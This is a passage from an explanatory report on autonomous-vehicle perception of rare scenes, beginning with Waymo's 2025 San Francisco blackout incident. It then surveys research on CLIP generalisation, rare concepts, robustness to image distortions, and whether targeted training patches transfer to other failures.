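On 20 December 2025, a power cut darkened traffic lights across nearly a third of San Francisco. Waymo had designed its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), but they sometimes requested a safety check from an agent before going. The company had introduced these checks as a precaution early in its deployment, when its fleet was smaller.

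According to Waymo's (2026) filing to the state's Public Utilities Commission, the first signals failed at about noon, and the cars had no notable trouble for several hours. At about 5 p.m., requests rose far above their usual level and answers slowed. Some cars waited at dark junctions for answers, which added to the congestion. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 p.m.

A queue like this can appear suddenly. Suppose 70 agents each need 30 seconds per request, so together they can answer 140 a minute, and ordinary driving elsewhere uses 50 of those, leaving 90 for the blackout. Suppose also that each car in the blackout reaches a junction that needs confirmation after every two minutes of driving. With 100 cars, the agents would receive 50 requests a minute from the blackout, which they could handle. With 500 cars, they would initially receive 250 a minute, and the queue would grow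 until each car waited about three and a half minutes at every such junction. These are not Waymo's figures, but they show why a system that copes with small outages can fail in a large one.

Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars spent some time in the affected area and made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes that the commission's rules class as needing outside help. More than 96% ended with the car driving on by itself. Waymo says some stops had other causes, such as congestion, so the total overstates the number caused by dark signals.

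Stopping was not always safe for others. *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) describes an ambulance that arrived 40 minutes late after a stationary Waymo car blocked its way. One emergency worker spent 53 minutes on Waymo's hotline, mostly on hold. Stopping when in doubt protects a car's passengers from a collision, but hundreds of stopped cars can block streets that firefighters need.

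The power cut also weakened several safeguards at once. Backups that look independent when one car breaks down can all fail together when the cause affects a whole city. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reports that Waymo's own facilities lost power and that the outage knocked out the mobile networks that remote help depends on. Some robotaxis blocked others. A commentary from Stanford CIS suggests that such a jam may be hard to clear if remote assistance treats each car separately, because some cars have to move before others can.

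Koopman told Fortune (2025) that the cause appeared to be an "operational management failure" and not faulty software in the cars. This largely fits Waymo's account, in which the cars recognised most dark signals. But the software determined when the cars requested help, and a higher threshold for requests would have shortened the queue but let more cars enter junctions based on a mistaken reading.

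Waymo has since added an alert for sudden rises in requests about dead signals, and a way to mark an area as blacked out so that cars there send fewer requests. Both changes target the failure that occurred, but an earthquake could block roads and damage networks without producing the same requests. Koopman argued in Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) that regulators should demand proof that the company could handle an earthquake. San Francisco's agencies want emergency plans that grow with the fleet, since each additional car can add requests to the same queue.

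### When nothing looks unusual

All these safeguards need some sign of trouble, such as an obstacle, a low score or a path that breaks a rule. A row of cones that closes a lane may give none, because each cone looks ordinary and lidar shows a gap wide enough for the car. If the car then misreads the scene, nothing would trigger a request for help. The same can happen with Koopman's construction worker holding a stop sign.

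Waymo gives the example of a burning vehicle beside lanes that are physically clear. In such a scene, its cars use a vision-language model, trained with Google's Gemini, that can prompt the car to turn round or take another route. Waymo says that these models help in situations far outside the standard training data, but are too slow for real-time control and lack spatial awareness on their own, so their output guides a faster system that does the driving. The car is safe here only if the model interprets the fire correctly, so Waymo too relies on broad training to cover cases its engineers did not list.

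## Whether models recognise kinds of scene that training left out

Waymo's cars rely on a vision-language model to interpret a burning vehicle beside the road. Such a model may have learned to interpret unfamiliar scenes, or it may have seen many pictures of burning cars from the web in training. The difference matters for scenes that are rare on the web as well as on the road, and ordinary test scores cannot show which explanation is right. For example, CLIP did very well on the paintings and other renditions in ImageNet-R. ImageNet-R tests generalisation in a model trained on ImageNet's photographs, but the web is full of paintings, so CLIP may have learned to handle them in training.

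To find out, researchers have removed pictures from the training data and trained CLIP again.

### Removing pictures that resemble the test

Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023), in *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, used LAION-400M, a public collection of about 400 million captioned web images. They measured the similarity between pictures with a trained CLIP model, on a scale with a maximum of 1. A model trained on the collection correctly classified about 69% of the test sketches that had a copy in the training data, but only 35% of those whose nearest training picture had a similarity of 0.38. Near copies therefore looked like a plausible reason for CLIP's high scores.

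To test this, they took 200 million of the web images, with duplicates removed, and added ImageNet's training pictures. They then deleted every web image that was more similar to a test picture than that picture's closest match in ImageNet. They trained a small version of CLIP from scratch on what was left. The table shows its accuracy on four test sets, before and after they removed the images that resembled each one.

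| Test set | Images removed | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-Sketch | 8.3 million | 50.2% | 44.8% |
| ImageNet-R | 5.7 million | 72.9% | 69.5% |
| ObjectNet | 0.27 million | 44.0% | 43.7% |
| ImageNet-V2 | 0.27 million | 59.7% | 59.8% |

The model trained without near copies of the sketches scored 68.3% on ImageNet. A model with that score trained only on ImageNet would be expected to get about 14% of the sketches right, but this one got 44.8%. Near copies explain only about five points of CLIP's advantage.

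ObjectNet shows objects at random angles. Very few of the web images used to train CLIP were closer to ObjectNet's pictures than ImageNet's were, and removing them made almost no difference to CLIP's results. CLIP's performance on objects in odd positions therefore does not seem to depend on having seen near copies in training.

However, the method works one test picture at a time. If the test contains a sketch of a dog, the method removes similar sketches of dogs from the training data but leaves sketches of cats. Mayilvahanan and colleagues said they had not measured how CLIP performs on a style absent from its training data, because they had no reliable way to find every image in that style.

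### Removing a whole style

In *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) hand-labelled 19,000 random images from a web collection. They counted images with fine texture as natural, which mostly meant photographs, and images with flat or simplified texture as renditions. They trained classifiers on 13,000 of the labelled images and used them to sort the rest of the collection. They kept only the images classified with very high confidence, which left 57 million natural images and 16 million renditions. They also cleaned the test sets, because several contained images of the wrong kind.

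They then trained CLIP from scratch on three sets of 57 million images. The table gives average accuracy on the cleaned tests.

| Training images | Accuracy on photographs | Accuracy on renditions |
|---|---|---|
| Natural images only | 39.7% | 17.8% |
| 44 million natural images and 13 million renditions | 39.0% | 40.8% |
| Random web images | 37.0% | 39.6% |

Without renditions in training, the model lost more than half its accuracy on them. The strict sorting also removed many ambiguous images, such as collages, but their absence probably didn't cause the drop. The mixed set lacked them too, and the model trained on it did slightly better on renditions than the one trained on random web images.

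Training on more photographs did not close the gap. With anywhere from 4 million to 57 million training images, the photograph-only model reached only about 40% of the ordinary model's accuracy on most rendition tests. Some of what it learned from photographs did carry over to renditions, since guessing among hundreds of classes would be right less than 1% of the time. Models trained on more photographs also needed far fewer renditions to reach a given accuracy on them.

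The result for photographs is more encouraging for driving. On tests that included ObjectNet, the photograph-only model had about the same effective robustness as models trained on everything, so CLIP's advantage on objects in odd positions doesn't depend on drawings. But nobody sorted the photographs by the position of the object, so the training data still contained things lying on their sides. The experiment cannot show how a model would do if it had never seen an overturned vehicle.

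### Why the two experiments point in different directions

The 2023 experiment suggests that CLIP generalises well, while the 2024 experiment suggests that it mostly needs examples of the relevant style. Both can be right because they removed different images from the training data. When the later team ran its classifiers on the images left over from 2023, it found that at least 6.4% of them, more than 11 million, were still renditions. A model could learn what drawings look like from those renditions and what dogs look like from photographs, then combine the two to recognise a drawing of a dog.

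A picture can be described by factors such as the type of object, its position, the style and the weather. A new scene may combine factor values that the model has only seen separately, such as a drawing of a dog for a model trained on drawings and dogs but no drawings of dogs. Recognising such a scene is a kind of interpolation. Other new scenes may contain a value that is missing from the training data, such as a new style or type of object. The 2023 experiment mostly tested new combinations, and the 2024 experiment tested a new style.

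Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2025) compared the two cases directly in *When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?* They tested every CLIP model on sketches of the same held-out classes. They trained each one on photographs of those classes and varied the rest of the training data.

| Training data besides photographs | Accuracy on the held-out sketches |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 19.5% |
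| Sketches of the other tested classes | 19.2% |
| Four other styles, no sketches | 30.1% |
| Four other styles and sketches of the other tested classes | 28.1% |
| Four other styles and sketches of classes outside the test | 36.9% |
| Four other styles and sketches of all tested classes | 44.3% |

Training on other styles, such as paintings and clip art, helped the models recognise sketches of classes whose sketches had been left out of training. This supports the argument for varied data. But even with the best mixture, a model trained without those sketches scored more than seven points below the model trained with them.

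Training on sketches of some classes slightly lowered accuracy on sketches of others. Kempf and colleagues suspected that the model was learning a shortcut, that any sketch must belong to one of the classes it had seen as sketches. When they replaced those sketches with sketches of things that were not possible answers in the test, accuracy rose by about eight or nine points. A driving network could learn a similar shortcut if a developer added thousands of images of overturned cars and none of overturned lorries. It might then treat anything lying on its side as a car.

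Training on varied styles also has limits. The models failed on Quickdraw, a set of very simple line drawings, even after training on all the other styles. Kempf and colleagues found that the models processed these drawings largely separately from other pictures, so what they had learned from those pictures was of little use.

### Accuracy and the number of examples

Removing pictures shows what happens when a style is absent, but not what happens when something is merely rare. In *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data*, Udandarao, Prabhu and colleagues (2024) measured how a model's accuracy depends on how often a concept appears in its training data. They listed 4,029 concepts, mostly objects, from 27 existing tests and counted the images of each in five training collections. An image counted only if its caption named the concept and an image-tagging program also found it in the picture.

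Accuracy rose roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of the count f:

accuracy ≈ a + b log₁₀ f.

Each tenfold increase in examples therefore adds b percentage points of accuracy. If b is 10 and a model recognises a concept 50% of the time after 1,000 examples, it would need 10,000 examples to reach 60% and 10 million to reach 90%. The line has to flatten eventually, because accuracy cannot pass 100%, but it fits the results over the range that Udandarao and colleagues studied.

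The researchers checked whether near copies of the test pictures explained the pattern. After they removed the 50 million images most similar to the tests from a collection of 200 million, accuracy fell but still followed the logarithm of how often a concept appeared in training. The same relationship held for models trained on 30 million computer-generated images, in which the concepts had quite different frequencies.

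They also built a test of about 130,000 pictures covering the 290 concepts that were rarest across the collections. The 40 CLIP models they tried scored up to 20 percentage points lower on it than on ImageNet. Rarity may not explain all of that drop, since the concepts include worm snakes and tropical kingbirds, which are easy to confuse with other snakes and birds. But ImageNet also has lookalikes, including more than a hundred breeds of dog.

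One result suggests that scale helps. Among the larger models, each extra point on ImageNet went with about 1.58 extra points on the rare concepts, so the gap between the two was narrowing. But concepts that were rare in one web collection were usually rare in the others, with correlations between 0.63 and 0.97, so another web collection would mostly add pictures of common things. A company that needs pictures of rare objects on roads would probably have to rely on its own recordings.

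### New combinations of familiar things

A count of concepts says little about an overturned lorry, where only the combination of object and position is rare. *Impact of Pretraining Word Co-occurrence on Compositional Generalization in Multimodal Models* (2025) examines such pairs with a measure called pointwise mutual information:

PMI(a, b) = ln [P(a, b) / (P(a) P(b))].

Pointwise mutual information (PMI) compares how often two concepts appear together with how often they would by chance. Suppose one image in 100 shows a lorry and one in 10,000 shows something overturned. By chance, one in a million would show both. If the real figure is one in 100 million, the ratio of real to chance is 0.01, and the PMI is its natural log, about −4.6.

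The researchers generated pictures of concept pairs with a range of PMI values and asked CLIP to name one concept in each. Accuracy had a 0.99 correlation with PMI, and the gap in accuracy was 18%. The correlation must describe averages, since CLIP's answer to any single picture is either right or wrong. Larger models helped only a little. Collecting examples of every combination isn't feasible, because the number of combinations grows too fast.

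*Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?* (2025) reports more hopeful results. In controlled experiments with single objects, models got better at recognising new combinations of object and attribute when the training data covered more attribute values and more combinations, but not when there was simply more data of the same kind.

The paper also proves that a model can need surprisingly few combinations if its features add up. In such a model, the numbers for a picture are the sum of one part for the object and one for its position, so

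features(overturned lorry) = features(overturned car) + features(upright lorry) − features(upright car).

A model with this structure could work out what an overturned lorry looks like without having seen one. According to the theorem, it needs to see each object and each position in only two combinations. With 100 types of object and 20 positions, about 200 of the 2,000 combinations could be enough. The theorem does not show that real networks have this structure. An overturned lorry also exposes surfaces, such as its underside, that are hidden when a lorry is upright.

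Scenes with several objects are also difficult because the model has to work out which property belongs to which object. *How can embedding models bind concepts?* (2026) reports that CLIP's ability to do this does not extend to unseen combinations. A model may detect red, blue, a cube and a sphere without representing which object is red. Koopman's construction worker holding a stop sign poses a related problem.

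This kind of model does not seem to be inherently limited in this way. The researchers trained models like CLIP from scratch on artificial scenes, controlling what share of the possible objects appeared in training. They then tested the models on the objects left out, partly by swapping properties between two objects. When the share was small, the models did about as well as if they had only a list of the properties present. As the share grew, accuracy on unseen objects rose sharply to nearly perfect. Real roads vary in far more ways than these scenes, and nobody can list all the possible variations, so it is hard to say what share of them a driving company's recordings cover.

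### Distortions made to be new

Li and colleagues distorted the test pictures instead of deleting pictures from the training set, because retraining a model takes a lot of computation. The distortions disrupt the texture, colour and edges that models often rely on. One overlays an image with shapes, another redraws it as short vertical lines, and a third, called "glitched", shifts strips of it sideways.

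Nobody can search the web for every possible distortion, so the researchers checked the novelty of these pictures in several other ways. One was a score that compares the features of two image collections and is higher when they differ more. The score between LAION's images and the new pictures was about 70, compared with about 40 for an older set of blurred, noisy and otherwise corrupted pictures. The new pictures are therefore further from the training data, although the score cannot prove that the training data contained nothing similar.

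The next table gives accuracy averaged over five strengths of each distortion. EVA is the best model overall, and ResNet-50 is an older network trained only on ImageNet.

| Distortion | Best person | Average person | EVA | GPT-4o | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mosaic | 58.0% | 50.8% | 48.8% | 42.8% | 28.0% |
| Glitched | 78.7% | 71.0% | 70.8% | 65.1% | 20.8% |
| Vertical lines | 55.3% | 43.6% | 53.6% | 45.4% | 18.8% |
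| Geometric shapes | 40.4% | 34.3% | 81.0% | 54.2% | 21.2% |
| Stickers | 35.7% | 29.1% | 53.4% | 36.5% | 7.0% |
| Checkerboard of light and dark | 63.4% | 53.1% | 97.2% | 80.1% | 23.4% |
| All six | 55.2% | 47.0% | 67.5% | 54.1% | 19.9% |

The best person still beat EVA on the first three distortions, though a related model, EVA02, nearly matched that person on glitched images and did better on vertical lines. People kept a clear lead on mosaics and on the strongest version of the vertical lines. EVA was far ahead on the other distortions. GPT-4o, a general vision-language model from 2024, did about as well as the best person overall.

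This is real progress since ResNet-50, but the comparison has limits. People saw each picture for only 2.5 seconds. The pictures came from ImageNet, so the models had learned the objects and their typical backgrounds well. At the highest strength, stickers covered about 92% of the object, and Li and colleagues think models sometimes correctly inferred the object from what remained of the background. In a car, a network that infers a lorry from a motorway would usually be right, but it could fail in the rare scenes where recognition matters most.

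Models also make different mistakes from people. Li and colleagues measured this with

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e),

where p_o is the share of pictures that a person and a model both get right or both get wrong, and p_e is the share expected by chance. A value of 1 means that they fail on exactly the same pictures, and 0 means that they agree no more than chance. The values ranged from about 0.15 to 0.45.

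Suppose a person and a model are each right 70% of the time. By chance they would agree on 0.7² + 0.3² = 58% of the pictures. If they actually agree on 70%, κ is 0.12/0.42, or about 0.29, and the person is right on half of the pictures the model gets wrong. A driving system could therefore match people's average accuracy and still miss obstacles that almost any driver would notice.

### Keeping what broad training taught

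A driving company usually starts with a broadly trained network and adapts it to its own task. CLIP lost much of its robustness when Radford and colleagues adapted it to ImageNet by fitting a classifier. Jones, Zhou and Pattinson (2025), in *Pre-trained Visual Representations Generalize Where it Matters in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, studied a similar effect in simulated driving and a robot-arm task.

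A program learned by trial and error to drive along a four-lane motorway among 40 other vehicles. Its encoder, the part that turns camera images into numbers, was a small network trained from scratch, CLIP, or DINOv2, which had learned from 142 million unlabelled images. When the encoder was CLIP or DINOv2, it was either kept frozen, retrained in the last quarter of its layers, or retrained in full. The program trained in bright, clear weather. The milder test added cloud, fog and rain, and the harsher one took place at night in thick fog, sometimes with heavy rain.

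Driving scores ran from 0, the level random actions achieve, to 1, the theoretical maximum. With the encoder trained from scratch, the score fell by 79% in the weaker test and 87% in the stronger one. With a frozen DINOv2 encoder, it fell by only 6% and 33%. Fully retrained encoders handled the weaker test, but their scores collapsed in the stronger one.

In the robot task, the arm had to pick up objects from a table. All the encoders worked adequately with new objects and positions, and the one trained from scratch did best. When the researchers also gave the table a darker wood texture, the programs whose encoder was trained from scratch or fully retrained did worse than random, and the camera tended to turn away from the table. The fully retrained encoder had apparently come to depend on the old texture. Retraining only the last quarter of DINOv2's layers limited the fall to 28%.

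Performance in familiar conditions predicted performance under these shifts poorly, with correlations of −0.22 for driving and −0.50 for the arm. How well an encoder could still recognise ImageNet's classes after retraining, a measure of how much earlier learning it had retained, was a better predictor (correlations of 0.92 and 0.86). A developer who chooses between versions by their scores on ordinary roads could therefore pick the one that retained the least.

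The experiments used small encoders and only three training runs for each setting, and all the driving was simulated. The shifts were also easier than they seem, because DINOv2 and CLIP had very probably seen night and fog in their original training, even though the driving program had not. The frozen encoders could still represent these conditions, and the program combined them with a road it knew from clear weather.

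An encoder can also learn to ignore appearance without broad training. In *Robust Scene Transfer for PointGoal Navigation via Privileged-Sensor–Guided Contrastive Learning*, Zhalehmehrabi, Tezze and colleagues (2026) simulated a robot that had to reach a target without hitting obstacles. They showed its encoder the same obstacle layout in several surroundings, such as different warehouses, and trained it to produce similar numbers for each version. They also used simulated lidar to judge how alike two layouts were, so that the encoder would not learn to separate scenes with nearly the same free space. They then froze the encoder and trained the robot in a photo studio, using only its camera and basic readings such as speed and the direction of the target.

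The researchers report that the encoder did better than large pretrained vision models in unfamiliar indoor and outdoor places, although it had learned from just four simulated environments with 36,000 images each. Choosing what to vary can evidently matter more than having a very large number of images. But the researchers had to know in advance that appearance would change while the layout still mattered. There is no particular reason to expect an encoder trained this way to cope with a change they did not anticipate.

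### Rare classes on real roads

Real driving data also includes objects that rarely appear on the road. Peri's doctoral thesis at Carnegie Mellon, *Towards Scalable Open-World 3D Perception* (2026), studies detectors that locate and name objects in three dimensions. Peri says researchers have nearly solved this problem for a few common classes, such as cars and pedestrians, but rare ones, such as pushchairs and debris, remain difficult.

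Standard scores can hide poor detection of rare classes. In nuScenes, a widely used driving dataset, people labelled pushchairs and debris, but the usual test leaves both out. It also combines adults, children, police officers and construction workers into one pedestrian class. Because adults far outnumber the others, a detector can score well on pedestrians even if it detects children poorly. Peri instead scores the original classes separately and groups them by how many examples each has.

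When a detector misclassifies a rare object, it usually labels it as the most common class of the same general type. For example, it labels construction vehicles as cars and police officers as adults. Some of these mistakes are harmless, because a self-driving car should avoid pedestrians of every kind. But mistaking a police officer for another adult matters a great deal, since the officer may be directing traffic.

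Lidar gives only a sparse outline of an object, which makes it hard to tell a pushchair from an adult. Peri therefore trains a camera detector and a lidar detector separately and combines their results. The camera detector can then also learn from large collections of pictures that have no matching lidar data but contain more examples of rare classes. This method reached a mean average precision of 51.4 on nuScenes, 5.9 points above earlier work. That measure averages over the classes, so a rare class counts as much as a common one.

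The combined detector still fails when one of its parts does. It discards objects that only the camera detects, because it has no reliable distance for them, so it misses some heavily hidden cars. In one example, the lidar detector labelled a police officer an ordinary adult, and the camera detector labelled the same person a construction worker.

Peri also tested vision-language models that can search a picture for any object named in words. On COCO, a general collection of photographs, GroundingDINO scored 48 without any examples from the test's classes, while the best detectors designed to learn from a few examples scored 33. On other kinds of data, the models could apply a label to the wrong objects. On the web, "truck" often means a pickup, while in a driving dataset it may mean an articulated lorry. The model can recognise both vehicles but not which ones the dataset counts as trucks.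 Peri proposes to correct this with a few labelled examples, which is easier than teaching the model an object it has never seen.

The rare classes in nuScenes include only objects that people thought to label, so the scores don't show how a model handles types of object that nobody listed. Peri partly avoids this by also estimating how each lidar point moves between scans, and argues that for evasive action this motion matters more than an object's name. A model trained on several datasets did well even on data from sensors that were not used in its training. Relying on motion fits Waymo's approach, in which a car can avoid an obstacle without identifying it, although motion alone would not distinguish an overturned lorry from a wall.

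### Which kinds of rarity have become easier

Broad training has helped most with unusual viewing conditions. Large models now recognise familiar objects in fog, in darkness and under distortions that are probably absent from the web, as long as later training does not erase what they learned. Smaller models are much less reliable in these conditions.

It has also helped with familiar objects in unusual positions, such as the lorry in Taiwan. How much of this is generalisation remains unclear, because the web contains many pictures of overturned vehicles and none of these experiments removed them from the training data. The results for pairs of concepts suggest that models still do worst on the rarest combinations.

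Models have improved less at recognising unusual objects. Their accuracy still depends heavily on how many examples they have seen, and rare classes remain hard for driving detectors even when people have labelled them. There is hardly any evidence about scenes that are rare because of what they mean, such as a row of cones that closes a lane, because nearly all these tests measure only whether a model can name or find objects.

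A driving company could repeat the renditions experiment on its own recordings. It would remove every clip of a vehicle on its side, retrain the model and test it on overturned lorries. Then it would put back only the clips of overturned cars, retrain and test again. If accuracy on lorries recovered, the model would be combining what it had learned about lorries with what it had learned about overturned cars. If not, the company would need examples of each type of vehicle on its side.

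## Whether a patch helps with failures it was not made for

If a company trains its driving model on overturned cars and the model then also recognises overturned lorries, the patch has transferred. Much of the disagreement between Koopman and Mobileye is about how often this happens. Researchers have measured transfer mainly in image classifiers, because they can retrain a classifier in many ways and test every version on the same pictures.

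### A test with four levels

Engineers who have made a patch for overturned lorries can test it on four sets of pictures, each less like the failure they wanted to fix than the one before.

| Level | Test pictures | What the result shows |
|---|---|---|
| Same type | New pictures of overturned lorries | Whether the model learned the scene or memorised the training pictures |
| Related types | Overturned buses, vans and caravans | Whether the patch transfers to similar failures |
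| Unrelated types | Other known failures, such as cones that close a lane | Whether the patch helps or harms more widely |
| Ordinary data | Normal traffic | What the patch costs |

The new pictures have to come from different clips, since neighbouring video frames are almost identical. The related and unrelated types should be ones the model often gets wrong. If it already recognises 95% of overturned buses, the test can reveal harm, but the model has little room to improve. Engineers also need to train a second copy of the model in the same way on the same number of ordinary pictures, because any extra training can change the results.

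A rough measure of transfer is the ratio

transfer ratio = gain on other failures / gain on the targeted failures,

with both gains in percentage points of accuracy. A ratio of 1 means that the patch helps other failures as much as its own, 0 means that it doesn't help them, and a negative ratio means that it makes them worse.

### Training on one kind of noise

In *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks*, Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues (2018) trained copies of ResNet-50 to sort pictures into 16 everyday classes such as dogs, cars and chairs. Each copy learned from pictures with one distortion, such as blur, low contrast or noise. It did much better on that distortion than people, who saw each picture for a fifth of a second.

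Training a network on one distortion helped slightly with a few others and made performance worse on some. The benefit did not carry over even between two kinds of noise that look similar to people. Uniform noise changes the brightness of every pixel by a random amount, while salt-and-pepper noise turns randomly chosen pixels black or white. A network trained on either kind performed close to chance on the other.

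Geirhos and colleagues then trained networks on eight distortions at once, leaving out one kind of noise. Accuracy on the missing noise was between 11% and 14%, compared with about 6% for guessing and over 70% for a network trained on that noise. Even if transfer accounts for everything above guessing, the ratio of that gain to the gain from training on the noise itself is at most about 0.12. They concluded that training on distorted pictures would not solve the problem, because nobody can train on every possible distortion.

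Two years later, Rusak, Schott and colleagues (2020), in *A simple way to make neural networks robust against diverse image corruptions*, got better results from noise. They took a ResNet-50 already trained on ordinary pictures and trained it further, adding Gaussian noise to half of the pictures in each batch. This noise changes each pixel by a random amount, more often small than large. They tested the network on ImageNet-C, a copy of ImageNet's test pictures with 15 kinds of distortion, including noise, blur, snow, fog and compression.

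Three of the 15 distortions are kinds of noise, and the overall averages imply that accuracy on those rose from about 27% to 59%. On the other 12, accuracy rose from 42.3% to 47.1%. The transfer ratio, which is the gain on the other distortions divided by the gain on noise, is therefore about 4.8/32, or 0.15. On ordinary pictures, accuracy fell from 76.1% to 75.9%.

That is a low ratio, but the patch also helped with 12 other distortions. Their gains add up to about 58 points, compared with about 95 for the three kinds of noise, so more than a third of the total benefit came from failures the patch was not made for. In a heavy tail with thousands of failure types, a small improvement on many of them could be worth more than a complete fix for one. Slight harm to many types could also outweigh that fix.

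Rusak and colleagues attribute the difference from the 2018 results mainly to the strength of the noise. The earlier networks trained on far more severe noise, including pictures in which up to 95% of the pixels had turned black or white. They also started from scratch, whereas the later network built on what it had learned from clean pictures. Training with a single, well-chosen noise strength gave 47.1% on the other distortions, while a mixture of weaker strengths gave 45.2%.

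### How similarity affects transfer

In *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness*, Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021) asked why training on some altered pictures helps with distortions that the training left out. In one experiment, they trained networks on pictures combined with shifted or otherwise moved copies of themselves, then tested them on motion blur, which none had seen in training. These networks did much better than one trained on clean pictures, probably because overlaying shifted copies of a picture looks like blur. Changing the colours gave no such gain.

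To measure this kind of similarity, the researchers used h(x), the list of numbers that a trained network computes from a picture x. An alteration a, such as a shift or a change of colour, moves those numbers by an average of

f(a) = E[h(a(x)) − h(x)].

For a test distortion c, they calculate f(c) in the same way. The distance between the distortion and a set A of training alterations is

d(A, c) = min over a in A of ‖f(a) − f(c)‖.

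Because the formula takes the minimum, one similar alteration is enough to make the distance small, even if most of the others are very different. This matches how the networks behaved. When the researchers trained them on a mixture of motion blur and another kind of noise, errors on that noise stayed low until its share of the mixture was almost zero. A share of 1% is still ten thousand times larger than one in a million, so this result doesn't necessarily contradict Liu and Feng's account of rare examples getting lost in training.

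The researchers trained networks on each of the 512 combinations of nine simple alterations. For 12 of 15 distortions, the rank correlation between the training set's distance from the distortion and the network's error on it was above 0.6, where 1 would mean that a closer training set always gave fewer errors. Brightness and fog fitted the pattern less well.

If similarity explains the gains, methods that do well on ImageNet-C should do worse on distortions unlike those in it. Mintun and colleagues built 30 new distortions and kept the ten that differed most from those in ImageNet-C, at strengths that were about equally hard for an ordinary network. The table shows by how many percentage points each training method reduced the error rate.

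| Training method | Old distortions | New distortions | Share of the gain kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise in square patches | 8.8 | 1.1 | 13% |
| Noise that a second network learns to make as confusing as possible | 9.3 | 3.8 | 41% |
| AugMix, which blends chains of simple alterations | 8.9 | 5.3 | 60% |
| AugMix with DeepAugment, which also alters pictures inside a network | 17.1 | 9.4 | 55% |

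The second method comes from Rusak and colleagues, who had found that it helped with distortions other than noise. It lost most of that advantage on the new test. Methods that use a wider range of alterations kept more of their advantage, probably because they are more likely to include something close to a new distortion.

A larger network trained on loosely labelled pictures had an error rate of 38.1% on the old distortions and 39.2% on the new ones, keeping over 90% of its advantage over the ordinary ResNet-50. Its robustness did not come mainly from training on altered pictures, so there was less reason to expect it to depend on how closely the test distortions resembled them. The other gains were also uneven. Without two of the ten new distortions, training with noise in square patches would have lowered the error rate by only 0.2 points.

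### When one cure strengthens another failure

A patch can also make other failures worse. In *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*, Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2023) studied shortcuts, rules that usually give the right answer in the training data but for the wrong reason. For example, a network might learn to classify any vehicle next to a cow as a country vehicle.

In the UrbanCars dataset, a network has to tell urban cars, such as saloons and hatchbacks, from country cars, such as trucks and vans. Each picture shows a vehicle pasted onto a background, with another object to its right. The background can be urban, such as an alley, or country, such as a forest road. The object can also be urban, such as a fire hydrant, or country, such as a cow. In the training pictures, the background and the object each match the vehicle 95% of the time, independently of each other.

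The background and the object therefore both match the vehicle in 0.95 × 0.95 = 90.25% of the pictures, only one matches in 9.5%, and neither matches in 0.25%. The appendix to *A Whac a Mole Dilemma* gives a training set of 8,000 pictures, so neither matches in about 20 of them.

One method the researchers tried trains the network on whichever group of pictures has the highest average loss. Mobileye's scenario boosting has the same kind of objective. The method needs labels that define the groups, which the researchers based on the background, the object, or both. The table below shows the resulting accuracies, with the first column weighted to match the training data.

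| Labels supplied | Mix of pictures as in training | Wrong background only | Wrong object only | Both wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary training) | 97.6% | 82.3% | 86.4% | 28.4% |
| Background | 96.0% | 91.8% | 69.1% | 39.5% |
| Object | 95.7% | 64.3% | 95.2% | 40.8% |
| Both | 91.6% | 80.7% | 88.0% | 75.2% |

The background patch raised accuracy by 9.5 points on the failures it was made for but lowered it by 17.3 points on pictures with the wrong object, a transfer ratio of about −1.8. After training made the background less useful, the network came to depend more on the object, which still indicated the right answer in 95% of the pictures.

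If all four combinations of background and object were equally common, accuracy would be about 74% after ordinary training and still below 75% after either single patch. The single patches mostly replaced some failures with others. Only the patch for both shortcuts clearly improved accuracy, to about 84%, but it lowered accuracy by six points on pictures distributed like the training data. A developer who tested only on unusual backgrounds would have judged the patch successful and missed the new failures elsewhere.

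Finding the shortcuts automatically did not solve this. Some methods infer them from the mistakes of a partly trained network, much as Mobileye's Meteor starts from the current model's failures. One of these methods, EIIL, corrected a different shortcut depending on how long the network had trained first. After one pass through the training data, the network relied mainly on the background, and EIIL raised accuracy to 91.3% with the wrong background but left it at 70.8% with the wrong object. When EIIL started from the network after two passes, accuracy was 74.0% with the wrong background and 88.7% with the wrong object.

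UrbanCars has only two shortcuts, and both are unusually strong. The side effect was weaker on ordinary photographs. Li and colleagues found that many of ImageNet's training pictures of cardboard boxes carry a watermark in Chinese characters. When they added a similar watermark to all the test pictures, ResNet-50's accuracy fell from 76.1% to 49.4%. Training the network's last layer on pictures with random watermarks removed most of that loss. The network's measured reliance on backgrounds rose only from 5.19 to 5.34 points, too little to count as a real side effect.

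In the same study, training on restyled pictures (a patch against relying on texture) increased the watermark's effect on cardboard boxes from 30 to 36 percentage points. ImageNet has only 50 test pictures per class, so the increase amounts to three pictures. The results for UrbanCars are much stronger evidence.

A different design avoided the problem by giving the network a separate final layer for each shortcut and learning which layer to rely on for each picture. On UrbanCars, its accuracy was at least 90% in every column of the table. But the researchers had to know both shortcuts in advance, and people who discover failures one at a time don't have that knowledge.

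### A patch with 600 pictures

*Adaptive Testing of Computer Vision Models* (Gao, Ilharco and colleagues, 2022) describes a test close to the four-level test, but with a much stronger model, a large network called ViT-H/14. People using a search tool and a language model had found 30 groups of pictures that the model often got wrong, such as bananas on kitchen worktops. The groups covered six classes, including bananas, brooms and lemons. The researchers trained the model further on 20 pictures from each group, 600 in all, and trained another copy on 600 generic pictures of the same six classes.

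| Test pictures | Before | After generic pictures | After the patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| New pictures from the 30 groups | 72.6% | 82.5% | 91.2% |
| The same groups, from a different search engine | 76.7% | 82.9% | 90.6% |
| The six classes in five shifted tests | 78.0% | 82.1% | 84.0% |
| All classes in those tests | 77.7% | 78.0% | 78.2% |
| Groups chosen to reveal harm | 91.3% | 90.8% | 91.9% |
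| ImageNet | 88.4% | 88.5% | 88.4% |

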